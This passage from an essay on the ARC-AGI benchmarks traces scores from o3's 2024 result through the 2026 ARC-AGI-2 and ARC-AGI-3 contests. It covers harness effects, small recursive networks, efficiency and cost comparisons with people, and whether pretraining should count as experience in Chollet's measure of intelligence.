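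### The o3 result and its price

In December 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on the semi-private puzzles with six attempts at each, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. The first run cost roughly $26 a puzzle and the second an estimated $4,500, or about 170 times as much for a gain of 12 percentage points. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allow because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles to teach the basic concepts.

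The score doesn't show how much each factor contributed, because OpenAI has not said which pretrained model o3 used or how much reinforcement learning it received. But larger pretraining runs alone cannot explain the jump, because no model had come close to 75 per cent by answering directly, and GPT-4.5 still scored only about 10 per cent two months later. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model that used much less computation, and it scored 53 per cent at its medium setting.

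The price then fell quickly. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than the o3 preview for about $12 a puzzle, roughly 1/390 of the preview's price. Most of the saving came from making fewer attempts in parallel, which suggests that later models needed less trial and error to find the rule.

### A harder set of puzzles

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, partly because too many of the old puzzles could be solved by brute force. Together, the entries in the first contest, in 2020, had solved nearly half of the private puzzles, mostly by trying huge numbers of simple programs. The new set has the same format and assumes the same core knowledge, but its rules are more complex. Some puzzles involve several rules at once. In others, the rule depends on the context, or a shape has a meaning that the solver has to work out. For example, a harder version of the made-up puzzle from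 the first section might require drawing the row of cells across the page if the grid has a grey border and down the page if it doesn't.

People can still do these puzzles. ARC Prize tested candidate puzzles on members of the public, with between two and ten people attempting each one, and kept only those that at least two people solved. It therefore gives the human score as 100 per cent, though this is a score for the group rather than for a typical person.

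In early tests, the released version of o3 fell from 53 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 to about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, where GPT-4.5 scored below 1 per cent. These scores favour Chollet more than o3's success on ARC-AGI-1 did, because a solver with a general method should lose some accuracy when the rules get longer, but not almost all of it.

### The 2025 contest and the tiny networks

The 2025 contest drew 1,455 teams. NVARC, a team from NVIDIA, won with a score of 24.03 per cent at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, and the ARChitects came second with 16.53 per cent. NVARC trained its main model, which had up to 4 billion parameters, again on each puzzle's demonstrations. NVIDIA attributes the result to this technique and to a large collection of computer-generated puzzles, which meant that the final models only had to recognise and adapt patterns instead of carrying out a full program search.

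Commercial models were more accurate but cost more. In ARC Prize's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent at $2.20 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 per cent with Poetiq's refinement loop, but the loop raised its cost from $0.81 to about $31 a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues concluded that better engineering could probably close the remaining gap in accuracy, but that closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas.

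Their prize for the best paper went to Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau for the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters; GPT-3 has 25,000 times as many. The model starts with a draft answer and a set of internal working values. In each round, it updates the values several times using the puzzle and its current answer, then uses them to revise the answer. It gives its final grid after up to 16 rounds. It scored 45 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports scores of 50.0 and 8.3 per cent for a revised version, and cites a larger related model with 53.8 and 16.0 per cent.

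Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes an even cheaper system, a small transformer that starts from random parameters and trains for an hour and a half on a single consumer graphics card. Its training data include the test puzzles' demonstrations but not the answers to the test grids. It scored 44 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

None of these networks was trained on text, yet they scored about four times as high as GPT-4.5 on ARC-AGI-1. A moderate score on the easier puzzles therefore does not require pretraining on a vast body of text. Like CompressARC, Vakde's network did not need dense examples, since it learned from only about a thousand puzzles with different rules. But all of these networks did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, where large pretrained models later far outscored them.

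### The 2026 results

ARC Prize's *Results* shows commercial models improving quickly on ARC-AGI-2, from 89.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to 92.5 for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8 for GPT-6.2 in November. On ARC-AGI-1, ten entries are tied at 98.5 per cent, so that set can no longer distinguish between the leading models. But NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tested in October, scored only 22.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9 on ARC-AGI-2.

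Contest entries caught up under much tighter limits. Each system had to run offline for at most 12 hours on four modest graphics processors, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* puts the computing budget for such systems at $50 for 120 puzzles, or about $0.42 each. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 per cent on the private set and that four teams passed 85 per cent. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same winning score. Under the rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the grand prize was guaranteed to the top scorer, whatever the score, because this was the last official contest on ARC-AGI-2. Teams that passed 85 per cent earned a share of a separate bonus.

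| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o, answering directly | 5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7% | – | about $26 |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5% | – | about $4,500 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5, answering directly | about 10% | under 1% | – |
| November 2025 | NVARC, contest winner | – | 24.0% | $0.20 |
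| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's loop | – | 54% | about $31 |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | $0.45 (ARC-AGI-2) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | – |
| December 2026 | Chen, contest winner | – | 91.25% | about $0.42 at most |

Neither news report explains how Chen's system works. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which scored 87.22 per cent on the semi-private puzzles. This entry uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open language model that Frieder compressed to fit the contest hardware. Several copies of the model work on a puzzle independently, each writing and testing programs in its own workspace. A further stage inspects their solutions and revises the proposed grids. Frieder also trained a version of the model with reinforcement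 learning on records of the system's own work. He concludes that the score came from many design choices combined.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) describes an entry in the same contest that used the same open model and also had a tool for checking programs. Its best score was 56.67 per cent, 30 points below Frieder's. The two teams compressed and trained the model differently, so the gap has several causes, but the original pretraining is not one of them.

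At least for these puzzles, engineering seems to have been enough to achieve accuracy at low cost, though Chollet and colleagues had judged that this would need new science. Eleven months after that judgement, Chen's system was more accurate than any of the 2025 systems and far cheaper than most. Frieder's similar result came from carefully combining known methods and applying them to a stronger open model.

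### Program search without a neural network

Chollet preferred program search guided by neural networks. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present AlexNot, a recent program-search system that contains no neural network. It keeps a population of programs, varies them and favours those that give the shortest description of the demonstrations. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on the core knowledge the puzzles require, guide the search.

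AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the equivalent of solving 16 out of 120, which is far better than GPT-4.5 did. Each puzzle took about 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and cost $0.000035, less than 1/5,000 of NVARC's cost. But Case and Danger could study the public puzzles, and they wrote the detectors themselves, so the score partly reflects their own understanding of the problem, which counts as priors under Chollet's definition.

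They then combined AlexNot with NVARC's network and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, which they take as evidence that the two methods work better together. Nguyen and Trinh measured an average of 28.96 per cent for NVARC's released model and found that identical runs of a model like it varied by about two points. A gain of less than three points in a single run is too small to establish that combining the methods helps.

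Berman's later work suggests one reason pure program search struggles. In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*, he explains that many ARC-AGI-2 rules were too awkward to express in Python, so he had the language model write and improve instructions in plain English instead. But Frieder's system writes programs and did much better, so code itself was not the obstacle. The stronger systems share a capable language model that proposes the candidates. This fits the hybrid Chollet recommended, although the learned part contributes far more than he seemed to expect.

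### Training on similar puzzles

Critics object that the systems succeed because developers train them on enormous numbers of similar puzzles. NVARC used 3.26 million training samples, many of them variations of the same puzzles. The entry described in *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) used more than 2.3 million generated tasks. Nobody needs that much practice to solve one of these puzzles. In Chollet's formula, all of it counts as experience, which lowers the intelligence score even as accuracy rises.

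If coverage explained the results, though, adding many new rules should have helped. Nguyen and Trinh tested this by generating 95,993 puzzles from 12,000 rules checked for distinct behaviour. Further training on 1,920 real puzzles raised NVARC's model from 28.96 to 31.72 per cent, but none of the versions that also trained on the generated puzzles scored higher. The test is not decisive, because the model had already seen many synthetic puzzles and the new ones differed from real ones. For instance, the output grid had the same shape as the input in only 10 per cent of the generated examples, compared with 70 per cent in the public evaluation set.

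Commercial models raise a related problem, which Chollet and colleagues call overfitting on knowledge. ARC Prize sends models the grids as numbers, without naming the puzzles or saying that the numbers represent colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the correct colour code, so it must have encountered a lot of ARC material in training. Chollet and colleagues worry that the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones closely enough to give an advantage to a model that knows the public ones well, though they don't think Gemini had memorised the hidden answers. They could not tell whether companies had trained their models on ARC material on purpose, or how much it raised the scores.

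Chen's result is the best available evidence against leaks, because his system ran offline on puzzles that companies had not received. The objection about similarity remains, because the private puzzles have their own rules but come from the same designers and use the same small stock of concepts. On Chollet's scale, a high score on them may therefore show only broad generalisation within a familiar kind of puzzle, not the ability to handle a kind of task that developers have not prepared for.

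### Whether models find the intended rule

A correct grid can also come from the wrong rule. Claas Beger and Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute had found this in an earlier study of simpler ARC-style puzzles, where some models relied on unintended shortcuts and others stated a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. In *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell tested whether models that solve a puzzle can use its rule in other ways. With the made-up puzzle from the first section, whose answer is a row with one cell per shape in the colour of the largest shape, a model would have to pass five tests:

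- write a program that draws the correct row for any suitable grid;
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows the rule, with no mistakes;
- invent a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- start from a row of three yellow cells and draw a grid that would produce it.

They gave these tests to five leading models from early 2026, using the 400 public training puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84 to 89 per cent of the puzzles in the normal way, and two open models solved 63 and 73 per cent. But the models passed all five tests on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles, depending on the model. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models passed all five tests on 1 to 8 per cent.

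Some of this drop is expected, because even a model that usually passes each test will often fail at least one of the five. Luck also plays a large part. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 of those puzzles were the same. The researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning settings to save money, and they did not give the five tests to ordinary people for comparison. The new puzzles were also harder than those in the public training set, so unfamiliarity may not explain all of the difference.

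More tellingly, models often contradicted themselves. A model that had written a correct program for a puzzle's rule frequently broke that rule in its answers to the other tests. Each test began a new conversation, so the model had to find the rule again, and it sometimes found a different one. A person who had understood the puzzle would be unlikely to do this. A correct grid is therefore weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a person, though the finding doesn't show that the models retrieve stored answers. Nobody has yet published the same test on the models that saturated ARC-AGI-2 later in the year.

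### What scale contributed

The most informative comparisons keep the pretrained model fixed and change what it does with each puzzle, so any gain in accuracy comes from the work done on the puzzle. Greenblatt's result with GPT-4o is one of them. When ARC Prize tested Qwen3.8-27B on ARC-AGI-2, the model scored 22.8 per cent with little reasoning and 42.4 per cent with a lot. Under the contest's time limit, Nguyen and Trinh raised the same model's score from 26.81 to 44.03 per cent, mostly by managing its reasoning time better and having it check its answers with programs.

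Pretraining still matters when combined with that work. Berman's system scored 53.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its successor scored 79.6 per cent with Grok-4. Larger pretraining was not the only difference, because Berman had also switched from Python to English and Grok-4 had received far more reinforcement learning. But the results of networks that started from random parameters also suggest that pretraining matters. These networks adapted to the puzzles too, and the best of them, a 76-million-parameter model that Faisal mentions, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That was above NVARC's winning score of the year before but far below the scores of systems built on large language models.

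Chollet was right that larger pretraining runs alone would achieve little on these puzzles, but wrong if he meant that a system built around a language model could not learn to solve them. Patel's friends correctly predicted that a pretrained model would do well once it could spend more computation on each problem, although developers also trained the models on such puzzles. The results can't show how the same systems would do without that training, or when nobody provides demonstrations or explains the goal.

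## The record on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and how efficiently models learn

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of 135 small video games with no instructions or demonstrations. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by playing. The best language models scored below 1 per cent at launch, and by November one had scored 100 per cent. But the scores depend heavily on how much of its earlier thinking a model can keep from one move to the next.

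### How the games work

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the test, describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, with 16 possible colours. On each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. In the game labelled cd82, for example, one key rotates a container and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a pattern shown in the top left corner without being told that this is the goal.

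ARC Prize set out to measure four abilities. A player has to explore, because information comes only from acting. The player must then build a model of the game that predicts what each action will do, work out what to aim for, and plan a series of moves, correcting the plan when something unexpected happens. The grid puzzles mainly tested the ability to build a model.

Like the puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. They contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects, or conventions such as green for "go". Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers also tried to make every game different from the others. They used a test based on compression, which counted two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together.

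Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and reserves another 55 for its contest. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways, so similarity between public and hidden tasks, which weakened the evidence from the puzzles, is less of a problem here.

### The human baseline and the score

ARC Prize paid members of the public to play at a testing centre in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The median attempt lasted about seven and a half minutes. ARC Prize set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions used by the players who completed it, so the baseline represents a typical successful player.

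A model's score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the model used. If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 30, the score is (20/30)², or 44 per cent. At 40 actions it falls to 25 per cent, and at 100 to 4 per cent. ARC Prize stops a model at five times the baseline, because finishing any later would earn almost nothing. A model that beats the baseline gets some extra credit. The report's text limits this to 115 per cent for a level, although its printed formula squares 1.15 and so allows 132.

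Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the 44 per cent in the example, if earned on level 4, would add 4/21 × 44, or about 8 points, to the game's score. Levels the model does not complete score zero, and extra credit on other levels cannot make up for them.

This scale is demanding for people too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

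The score counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason between moves, or run code if it has the tools, for as long as its developers are willing to pay. ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures how much of a new game a player needs to see before mastering it. In Chollet's definition of intelligence, experience also includes relevant information from before the game.

### How the early models failed

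Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch, 0.50 per cent, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent. A much simpler system had scored 12.58 per cent in a 2025 preview contest with three hidden games, but the games were different, so the scores aren't directly comparable. That system was a small image-processing network that learned which actions changed the picture, and it earned its score by exploring as widely as possible. For the final version, ARC Prize aimed to exclude levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though it accepted that a player might solve some tutorial levels by luck.

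The next models did no better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize studied their failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. It wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare the strategy with the models' recorded reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. The analysis describes three kinds of failure.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but did not turn this into a rule it could use. In the game cd82, Opus had discovered by its fourth move that one key rotated the container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to reproduce the pattern.

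Models also mistook the games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the bat-and-ball game Breakout, and wasted its moves testing that idea.

Finally, a model could complete a level without understanding it. Opus finished the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while mistakenly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

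Chollet would expect a system that fetches stored programs to mistake a new game for Breakout. But the test software may have caused some of these failures. A model that loses its earlier reasoning after every move will find it hard to connect two observations or apply what it learned on one level to the next.

### What happened when models kept their reasoning

Scores began to rise in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's new model, which also completed five public games that no model had beaten.

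OpenAI was puzzled by the low score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics and completed Pokémon FireRed. It looked at the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can use during a test. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see a record of recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans and theories behind them. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

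OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. The other, called compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn. Some coverage compared the 38.3 per cent with Opus 5's 30.2, but Opus 5's score is for the hidden games, which are harder.

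ARC Prize had chosen a minimal harness because it concluded that a high score with a harness built for the games could reflect the designers' intelligence. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using only three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent in one game but left it at zero in another. OpenAI did not develop its settings for these games, and Chollet accepted them on that ground, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

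In September ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with a "provider adapter", which keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction. The second run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months is still very large.

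| Model (2026) | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, November | – | 99.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

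The latest models' best scores come from ARC Prize's results page, and their scores with the standard harness come from Faisal. The ranking depends on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter, but Claude Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of it when both have only their notes. The improvement is also limited to a few companies' models. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, solved 81.7 per cent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in November but scored only 2.55 per cent on the games, so a high score on the puzzles does not guarantee a high score on the games.

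### Where the adaptation takes place

A model's parameters stay frozen during a game with either harness, so anything it learns about the game must be in its context, the text and other saved state that it works from on each turn. The standard harness keeps only part of that context. The model is then like a person who forgets everything after each move except a page of notes, and has to decide what to write down before knowing what will matter. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to win under these conditions. But ARC Prize's human testers remembered their earlier thoughts, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

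Because the model is the same in both cases, the gap shows that Astra could find the rules and plan the moves. The standard harness lowered its score by limiting what it could build up over time. This counts against Chollet's 2024 remark that a model with frozen parameters is not learning anything on the fly. A model that starts a game without knowing the controls and ends up using fewer moves than most successful players has learned something in any ordinary sense, although it relies on software outside the network to preserve what it learned.

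Retained reasoning can't explain the whole gap. ARC Prize also ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including "none". With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 per cent at "none", 34 points higher than the best result with the standard harness. If the model did no private reasoning in that run, there was none to retain, so much of the benefit must have come from better handling of the history. With the standard harness, Astra did better at "none" (35.2 per cent) than at "low" (17.5 per cent). This may be because a model with private reasoning turned off does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the harness keeps. ARC Prize does not say whether this happened.

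In its technical report, ARC Prize predicted that companies would build the best general ideas from outside harnesses into their own systems, as they had done with chain-of-thought prompting. This makes it harder to separate a model from its harness. The 99.9 per cent score came from a larger system than the model alone, but customers also use such a system.

### Agents that write a model of the game

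Other developers let language models write and run code as they played. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), a paper on one such system, NOOA, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1 per cent on the public games with it. The model had scored 13.3 per cent on its own. In 22 of the 25 games, the agents saved a working program that modelled how the game behaved.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists several systems of this kind with higher scores. One of them, Retrodict, scored 99.9 per cent on the public games. It records every frame and makes another move only once it has a theory of the rules that reproduces everything that has happened so far. This resembles program search on the grid puzzles, with the game's history in place of the demonstrations. NVIDIA (2026) reports that another of its systems, AVO, raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent, though the first figure is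 for the hidden games and the second is for the public ones.

Developers can study the public games, which limits what these scores prove. To show this, ARC Prize added a "Human Intelligence Harness" to the leaderboard. The harness has as much human knowledge built in as possible, and it scored 95.3 per cent.

The official contest is a better check, because its games are hidden and the systems run offline. Each has nine hours on a single graphics processor. Frieder, whose entry for the grid puzzles came up in the previous section, built a related system for the games on the same open language model. Several steps repeat as it plays:

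1. An agent forms a hypothesis about the rules and tests it with a short batch of actions.
2. It records in its own files which rules it has confirmed, which ideas it has ruled out, and any scripts worth using again.
3. When the model's context fills up, a new one begins, and the agent continues from the files.

The system never trains its parameters on the test games, and it has no separate network trained to explore. After six hours, one of the submissions chosen for final scoring loaded parameters that had been improved by reinforcement learning, but it still learned each game only through its context and files. The best submission scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard. Another entry under the same limits, described in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), scored 16.53. Tufa Labs won the contest with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal, and nobody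 won the $700,000 grand prize.

In 2024 the best small systems on the grid puzzles had to change their parameters for each puzzle, and Chollet saw this as the crucial difference between them and ordinary language models. Frieder's system shows that a capable open model can adapt to more varied tasks without changing its parameters. The system's files are a form of memory, but the model itself determines what goes in them and how they are used.

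### Fewer moves than people

With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. These results contradicted ARC Prize's expectation before the launch that models would need far more exploration than people, even once they could finish the games.

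The comparison has weaknesses. ARC Prize paid testers in 90-minute sessions an extra $5 for each game they solved, so they had a reason to be quick but little reason to save moves. With more time and a reward for saving moves, they might have used fewer. Nobody told the models how the scoring worked, so they had no particular incentive to save moves either, but they could do much more reasoning before each action. Astra was therefore more efficient with information from the game, while people were probably more efficient with computation.

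Some efficiency figures also leave out practice. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 5 to complete all 183 levels of the public games in 7,448 actions, 43 per cent of the human baseline. In 22 of the 25 games, however, the official run followed earlier sessions that did not count towards the total, whereas the human players had only one attempt.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed with so few moves. For each game it invented a shorthand to track objects, rules and unfinished plans. In the game s5i5, where the player adjusts the lengths of coloured mechanisms, it wrote the three-step plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which 8 and 10 stand for colours. Another note, "rotate=(49,18)", recorded where to click to rotate something. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

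When ARC Prize gave Astra tools for running code, Astra wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. A fourth compared the predictions with what happened on the screen.

This is hard to describe as fetching a stored program. The training data surely included methods for searching a maze, but not the rules of the game, which Astra had to discover and combine with those methods. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product built and used such models. He added that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the system worked.

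Developers may also have trained the models on many similar games. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games, and found far less improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC Prize had. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a conventional puzzle before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the people behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. Nobody has published a similar comparison for Astra.

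### Is pretraining like evolution or like a lifetime?

Chollet's formula for intelligence divides by priors and experience. Someone who accepts it can still dispute that Astra is intelligent, because the number of moves it makes in a game doesn't include everything it learned beforehand.

Language models usually train on far more language than children hear. BabyLM, a research contest to train language models on amounts of text closer to what children get, limits them to 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times the BabyLM limit. Companies rarely publish the figures for their latest models.

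Children learn from sight, touch and movement as well as words, which is why LeCun objects to learning from text. Counting all of this data would make the gap between children and models much smaller. But children born blind also learn to speak and reason, so the extra data from sight can't explain most of the difference in how quickly people and models learn.

One defence of the models is that pretraining should be compared with evolution rather than with a person's learning. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years, while a network starts pretraining with random parameters. On this view, a model's "lifetime" begins when it receives a prompt, so Astra's learning in a new game should be compared with a person's learning in the same game, as ARC-AGI-3 does.

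Priors and experience are both in the denominator of Chollet's formula, but the choice between these views still matters. Priors can't amount to more than the whole solution, while wasteful training can make experience many times larger.

Suppose the shortest program for playing a game is 100 bits long and the generalisation difficulty is 0.4. A model has 90 of the bits after pretraining and gets the other 10 by playing. If pretraining counts as evolution, the model's fraction is 0.4 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.4. If pretraining instead counts as experience, and the model had to encounter those 90 bits 100 times before it retained them, its experience is 90 + 0.1 and the fraction is about 0.004.

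A person, by comparison, might be born with 30 of the bits, receive another 60 twice in childhood, and learn the last 10 in the game. That person's fraction would be 0.4 / (0.3 + 1.2 + 0.1), or 0.25. The model is therefore ahead of the person on one view and more than fifty times behind on the other, although it plays the game in the same way. The numbers are invented, but real ones would have the same problem.

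Neither comparison fits well. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs of two bits each, so it contains at most about 0.8 gigabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, even a model with 8 billion parameters can store more than four times as much, and frontier models are much larger. Evolution also can't have given anyone knowledge of English, Python or Tetris. People learn these after birth, and a model learns them in pretraining, so much of pretraining must count as experience.

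Counting all of pretraining as experience, however, would be unfair to the model. Some of it teaches the network things that people are probably born ready to learn quickly, such as that objects persist. The games are meant to rely on this core knowledge, and nobody knows how much pretraining a network needs to acquire it.

Vakde, whose small transformer started from random parameters, considers sample efficiency the most important problem in AI. Vakde also regards even ARC-AGI-1 as unsolved for systems with no pretraining, no large stock of synthetic puzzles and few built-in assumptions. A system that succeeded on both the puzzles and the games under those conditions would meet Chollet's standard under either view of pretraining.

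Whether to count pretraining depends on the question. Someone asking whether an existing model can handle a new task should count only the learning that happens after the model is given the task, because the pretraining is already done. But pretraining should count in judging whether the field has discovered how to make models learn as people do, and by that measure a large gap remains. Patel's argument about scaling is more about the first question, since he did not claim that the training itself would be efficient.

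### What a game costs

ARC Prize also compared the cost of Astra's runs with what it had paid people. Testers received at least $115 per session and tried about nine games, or $12.78 per attempt. Astra's $26,000 run covered 55 games, so each game cost about $475, 37 times as much as a human attempt. With the adapter, each game cost about $342.

This overstates the difference a little, because many human attempts failed. If six of ten people finish a game and each earns the $5 bonus, a completed game costs about $26. If only two finish, it costs about $69. Astra completed nearly every game with the adapter, so it costs 5 to 13 times as much as people per completed game.

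Cheaper systems have nearly closed this gap on the public games. One agent on the community leaderboard writes a Python model of each game and uses it to plan. It scored 99 per cent for $400, or $16 a game. The developer reported this score himself, and the public games are easier, but the result suggests that the price of Astra's runs is not a lasting limit.

The energy comparison is much less favourable to machines. A brain uses about 20 watts, and ARC Prize puts the cost of that electricity at less than a tenth of a cent per game. But an API price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as power, so comparing it with the brain's electricity alone exaggerates the difference. Neither comparison includes the cost of pretraining a model or raising a person.

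With the standard harness, Astra's run cost about half as much at maximum reasoning effort ($26,098) as with reasoning turned off ($49,791), probably because the model wasted fewer moves. The adapter used 49 per cent fewer tokens than the standard harness on the runs that succeeded with both.

### What the games leave out

ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached 99.9 per cent. It called the result a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but pointed out that the games have a narrow format, that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and that every game has a fixed goal. Outside a game, a person often has to act on unreliable information or decide whether a goal is worth pursuing.

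The games are also short, with a soft limit of 20 minutes for testers, and a model never has to carry what it learned in one game into the next. ARC-AGI-3 scores are therefore weak evidence of whether a system can keep building skills over months of work, as people do in a new job.

The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on the "invention gap", with tasks that require a solver to invent ideas instead of applying known ones. ARC Prize had said in September that it was looking for ways to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Such a test will be harder to score than a game with a winning screen, because the designers will need a way to recognise good ideas they haven't thought of themselves.

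## What the System 1 claim implied for forecasts, and how they fared

If Chollet was right in June 2024, nobody could predict when AGI would arrive by watching language models improve. He thought developers were enlarging a memory, while the models still lacked the ability to handle new problems. A larger memory would be enough to keep raising scores on ordinary benchmarks, so forecasters could measure progress towards AGI only with a test that resisted memorisation, such as ARC.

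AGI would then depend on a new idea, and it is hard to predict when somebody will find one. If the chance of finding the right idea is 5 per cent each year, the chance of finding it within n years is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40 per cent after ten years and passes one half in the fourteenth. As long as the yearly chance stays the same, the expected wait after five years without success is as long as it was at the start.

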